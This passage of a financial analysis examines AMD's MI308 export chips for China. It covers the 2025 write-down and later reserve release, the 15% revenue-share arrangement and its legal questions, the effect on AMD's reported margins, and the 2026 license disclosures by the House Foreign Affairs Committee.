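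In August AMD had been waiting mainly for the government, but by November it was also unsure of its customers. Chinese regulators had questioned Nvidia about the H20 in July, and such pressure may have made buyers of American chips more hesitant, but Su's reported remarks were about demand in general. The forecast proved too cautious, since AMD sold $390 million of the chips before the quarter ended on December 27.

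### The 15% arrangement

In August 2025 the Trump administration offered to let Nvidia sell the H20 and AMD sell the MI308 in China in return for 15% of the revenue, Fortune reported. Because the share applied to revenue, not profit, a company would owe it even on chips sold at a loss.

Critics raised two legal objections. The Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State", and a compulsory payment on export sales looks much like such a tax. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also bars the government from charging a fee in connection with a license application. White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt responded that the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and mechanics.

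The government could argue that the companies agreed to the payment voluntarily, so it was neither a tax nor a fee. That argument is fairly weak if a company could not get a license without agreeing. But the companies with the clearest standing to sue wanted the licenses, so a court challenge was unlikely.

Su said in December 2025 that AMD was prepared to pay the 15%. On $390 million of sales, that would come to about $59 million. AMD did not mention any such payment when it announced its fourth-quarter results.

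### How written-down chips raise the gross margin

A company cannot write its inventory back up when a market reopens, but it can sell the goods. In an invented example, AMD spends $6,000 on a half-finished chip and writes off the full amount. It later spends $2,000 to finish the chip and sells it for $12,000. Because the chip is on the books at zero, the only cost recorded against the sale is the later $2,000. Gross profit is $10,000, a margin of 83%.

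Without the write-down, the same sale would have cost $8,000 and earned $4,000, a margin of 33%. With it, the company loses $6,000 in the earlier period and gains $10,000 in the later one, so the write-down shifts profit between periods but leaves the total at $4,000. A reported "release" of an inventory reserve usually means the cost that the company no longer has to charge against the sale, which is $6,000 here.

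AMD (2026) reported on February 3, 2026 that the release and the China sales together had added $430 million to gross profit. Subtracting the $360 million release leaves about $70 million from the sales.

| Fourth quarter of 2025, non-GAAP | Revenue ($ million) | Gross profit ($ million) | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 10,270 | 5,855 | 57.0% |
| Without the release | 10,270 | 5,495 | 53.5% |
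| Without the release and the China MI308 sales | 9,880 | 5,425 | 54.9% |

AMD published the gross profit in the first and last rows, with margins rounded to 57% and 55%. Subtracting only the release gives the middle row. The release raised AMD's margin by about 3.5 points, while the MI308 sales, at their ordinary cost, would have lowered it by more than a point.

The sales had this effect because their margin was only 18% ($70 million on $390 million), far below AMD's usual margin. Jean Hu had said in May that the MI308 was at the low end of AMD's data center GPUs, but 18% is lower than that remark would suggest. A 15% payment to the government could explain part of the gap. If AMD paid it and counted it as a cost of sales, the margin before the payment would have been about 33%. AMD did not publish the costs needed to confirm this.

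The $430 million is also larger than the revenue from the chips. Gross profit on the chips could not exceed that revenue even if they had no cost, so at least $40 million must have come from something other than the China sales. The figures are approximate, but rounding is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

The release most likely came from the reserve for supplier orders. AMD described it as covering "inventory and related charges", the same words it had used for the charge. A company that no longer expects to lose money on an order can remove the liability from its accounts, even though it cannot write up inventory. If so, the original $800 million included supplier orders, a point AMD's second-quarter 10-Q left unclear. AMD might instead have used some of the written-down materials in other products, or sold some MI308s outside China.

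AMD included both the charge and the release in its headline non-GAAP results, and each time it also published an adjusted margin. Its non-GAAP results excluded both the 2024 loss at a contract manufacturer and the $67 million AMD recovered from that loss in the third quarter of 2025.

Still, the release and the China sales improved the results of an already good quarter. AMD reported record non-GAAP operating income of $2,854 million. Without the $430 million, it would have been $2,424 million, above the previous quarter's $2,238 million. At AMD's 13% non-GAAP tax rate, the $430 million accounted for about $0.23 of the $1.53 in earnings per share.

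### How much AMD recovered

The release reversed 45% of the original charge. AMD reported net charges of about $440 million for the full year. Its non-GAAP gross margin fell from 53% in 2024 to 52% in 2025. Without the export control charges, it would have risen slightly, to about 54%.

AMD recovered less of the lost revenue. In May it had estimated that it would lose $1.5 billion of 2025 sales, and the $390 million is about a quarter of that. If the estimate was right, AMD still lost about $1.1 billion of sales.

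The remaining $440 million may not be a permanent loss. AMD may have kept some of the chips and materials, valued at little or nothing in its accounts, and any later sale would again bring in revenue at an unusually low cost. It may also have scrapped some. The results announcement does not show how many unsold MI308s AMD still had at the end of 2025.

### The MI308 fades from AMD's reports

AMD forecast revenue of about $9.8 billion, plus or minus $300 million, for the first quarter of 2026. The forecast included about $100 million of MI308 sales to China, roughly a quarter of what it had sold there in the previous three months.

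AMD also forecast a gross margin of about 55%, the same as the fourth-quarter margin without the MI308. The amounts are too small for this to show whether AMD expected a further release. Even if the chips had cost nothing, $100 million of sales would have raised the margin by only about half a point.

AMD (2026) then reported first-quarter revenue of $10.3 billion, above the top of its forecast range, and a margin of 55%. Revenue beat the forecast by much more than the $100 million expected from MI308 sales, so the result does not show whether AMD made those sales.

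In its 10-Q for the second quarter of 2026, AMD said Data Center revenue grew in the first half of the year mainly because of its EPYC server processors and MI350 chips. It attributed the higher gross margin to the absence of the 2025 charge and a more profitable product mix, and did not cite another release. AMD may have left small MI308 sales or releases unmentioned, since its gross profit for the half year was $11.6 billion.

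AMD (2026) forecast third-quarter revenue of about $13 billion when it announced its second-quarter results on August 4, and the forecast did not mention the MI308. AMD had thought $100 million of MI308 sales worth mentioning in February, so it probably expected little or no revenue from the chip in the third quarter.

AMD's third-quarter revenue was $13,377 million, according to ifeng's *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026). Data Center revenue nearly doubled from a year earlier to $8,546 million, which AMD attributed to demand for EPYC processors and the launch of its MI450 chips. Another $390 million of MI308 sales would have made up less than 5% of Data Center revenue that quarter. AMD forecast revenue of about $17 billion for the fourth quarter.

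The 2025 charge inflated AMD's reported growth a year later. In August 2026, AMD reported that non-GAAP operating income had risen 245% from the second quarter of 2025. Adding the $800 million back to the 2025 figure reduces the increase to 82%. GAAP gross margin rose 14 points, but only about 4 points without the charge. AMD disclosed the charge in footnotes to its tables. According to StatementDog's transcript of the call, *超微半導體 (AMD) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), AMD told analysts that its year-over-year comparisons would exclude the charge unless it noted otherwise.

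### The 2026 policy favored a stronger chip

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 and similar products. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its rule on case-by-case review on January 13, 2026, and the rule also covers AMD's MI325X.

The MI325X is a more powerful Instinct chip that AMD did not weaken for China. The rule covers chips with a "total processing performance" (a measure of computing power) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (Federal Register, 2026).

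AMD had received its first MI308 licenses before this rule existed, so the rule cannot explain the sales in the fourth quarter of 2025, though it may help explain why they did not last. The MI308's main advantage in China was that it was the best chip AMD could sell there. Once Chinese companies had a chance of buying the MI325X, they had less reason to order the MI308.

Under the new policy, chips made outside the United States also have to enter the country and incur a 25% duty before the company can export them under a license, according to *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a note by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. An import duty avoids the most obvious constitutional objection to the 15% arrangement, which is that the Constitution bans taxes on exports.

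The law firm was describing the H200 and its equivalents, and it is unclear whether the duty also applied to the MI308. If it did, the cost would have been 25% of the sale price, which exceeds an 18% margin. AMD could still have reported a profit on chips it had already written off, but it would have had little reason to make new ones.

### Which chips the November 2026 records cover

On November 19, 2026, Representative Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licensing data that the government normally keeps confidential. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000. The announcement covers Nvidia and AMD together and names no chip models.

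AMD had applied to export 600,000 of these chips, and BIS approved 300,000, or half, according to Caixin's *AMD遭做空股价跌近8% 美众议院披露其对华芯片出口数据* (2026). Subtracting AMD's figures from the totals leaves Nvidia with approval for about 579,000 of 2.8 million chips, or 21%.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists AMD's four buyers as subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent, the ride-hailing company DiDi and the video platform Kuaishou, each with approval for 75,000 chips. Nvidia also received approval to sell 75,000 chips to each of three large customers, so BIS may have capped what each supplier could sell to one buyer. ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026) reports that Alibaba sought 950,000 chips and got approval for 75,000. Nvidia told reporters that the licenses came with strict conditions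 and volume limits.

AMD's 300,000 chips are very probably MI325Xs. EconoTimes connects the licenses to the H200 and the MI325X, and ServerNews, citing Bloomberg, reports that the 3.4 million requests were for those two products. The dates also fit, since BIS granted the approvals between December 2025 and May 2026, and AMD already had MI308 licenses by early November 2025. AMD had also shipped MI308s by the end of December, but BIS marked the approved transactions in these tables "Approved, not shipped."

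The quantity is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. If the $1.5 billion of MI308 sales that AMD expected to lose in 2025 had covered 300,000 chips, each would have sold for only $5,000, which is implausibly cheap for a data center AI chip. But AMD could have sought licenses for far more MI308s than it had planned to sell in 2025.

Caixin reported in November that the 300,000 chips had still not shipped. BIS dated the tables May 11, 2026, so, as EconoTimes points out, they do not establish whether the companies shipped any of the chips later. According to ServerNews, AMD responded to the disclosure by saying that it complies with US export controls. ServerNews described the Chinese market as practically closed to both companies. Nvidia had by then stopped selling the H200 in China even though it held licenses.

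Any MI325X sales would bring AMD new revenue from China but would not recover the rest of the write-down, which covered MI308 chips and materials.
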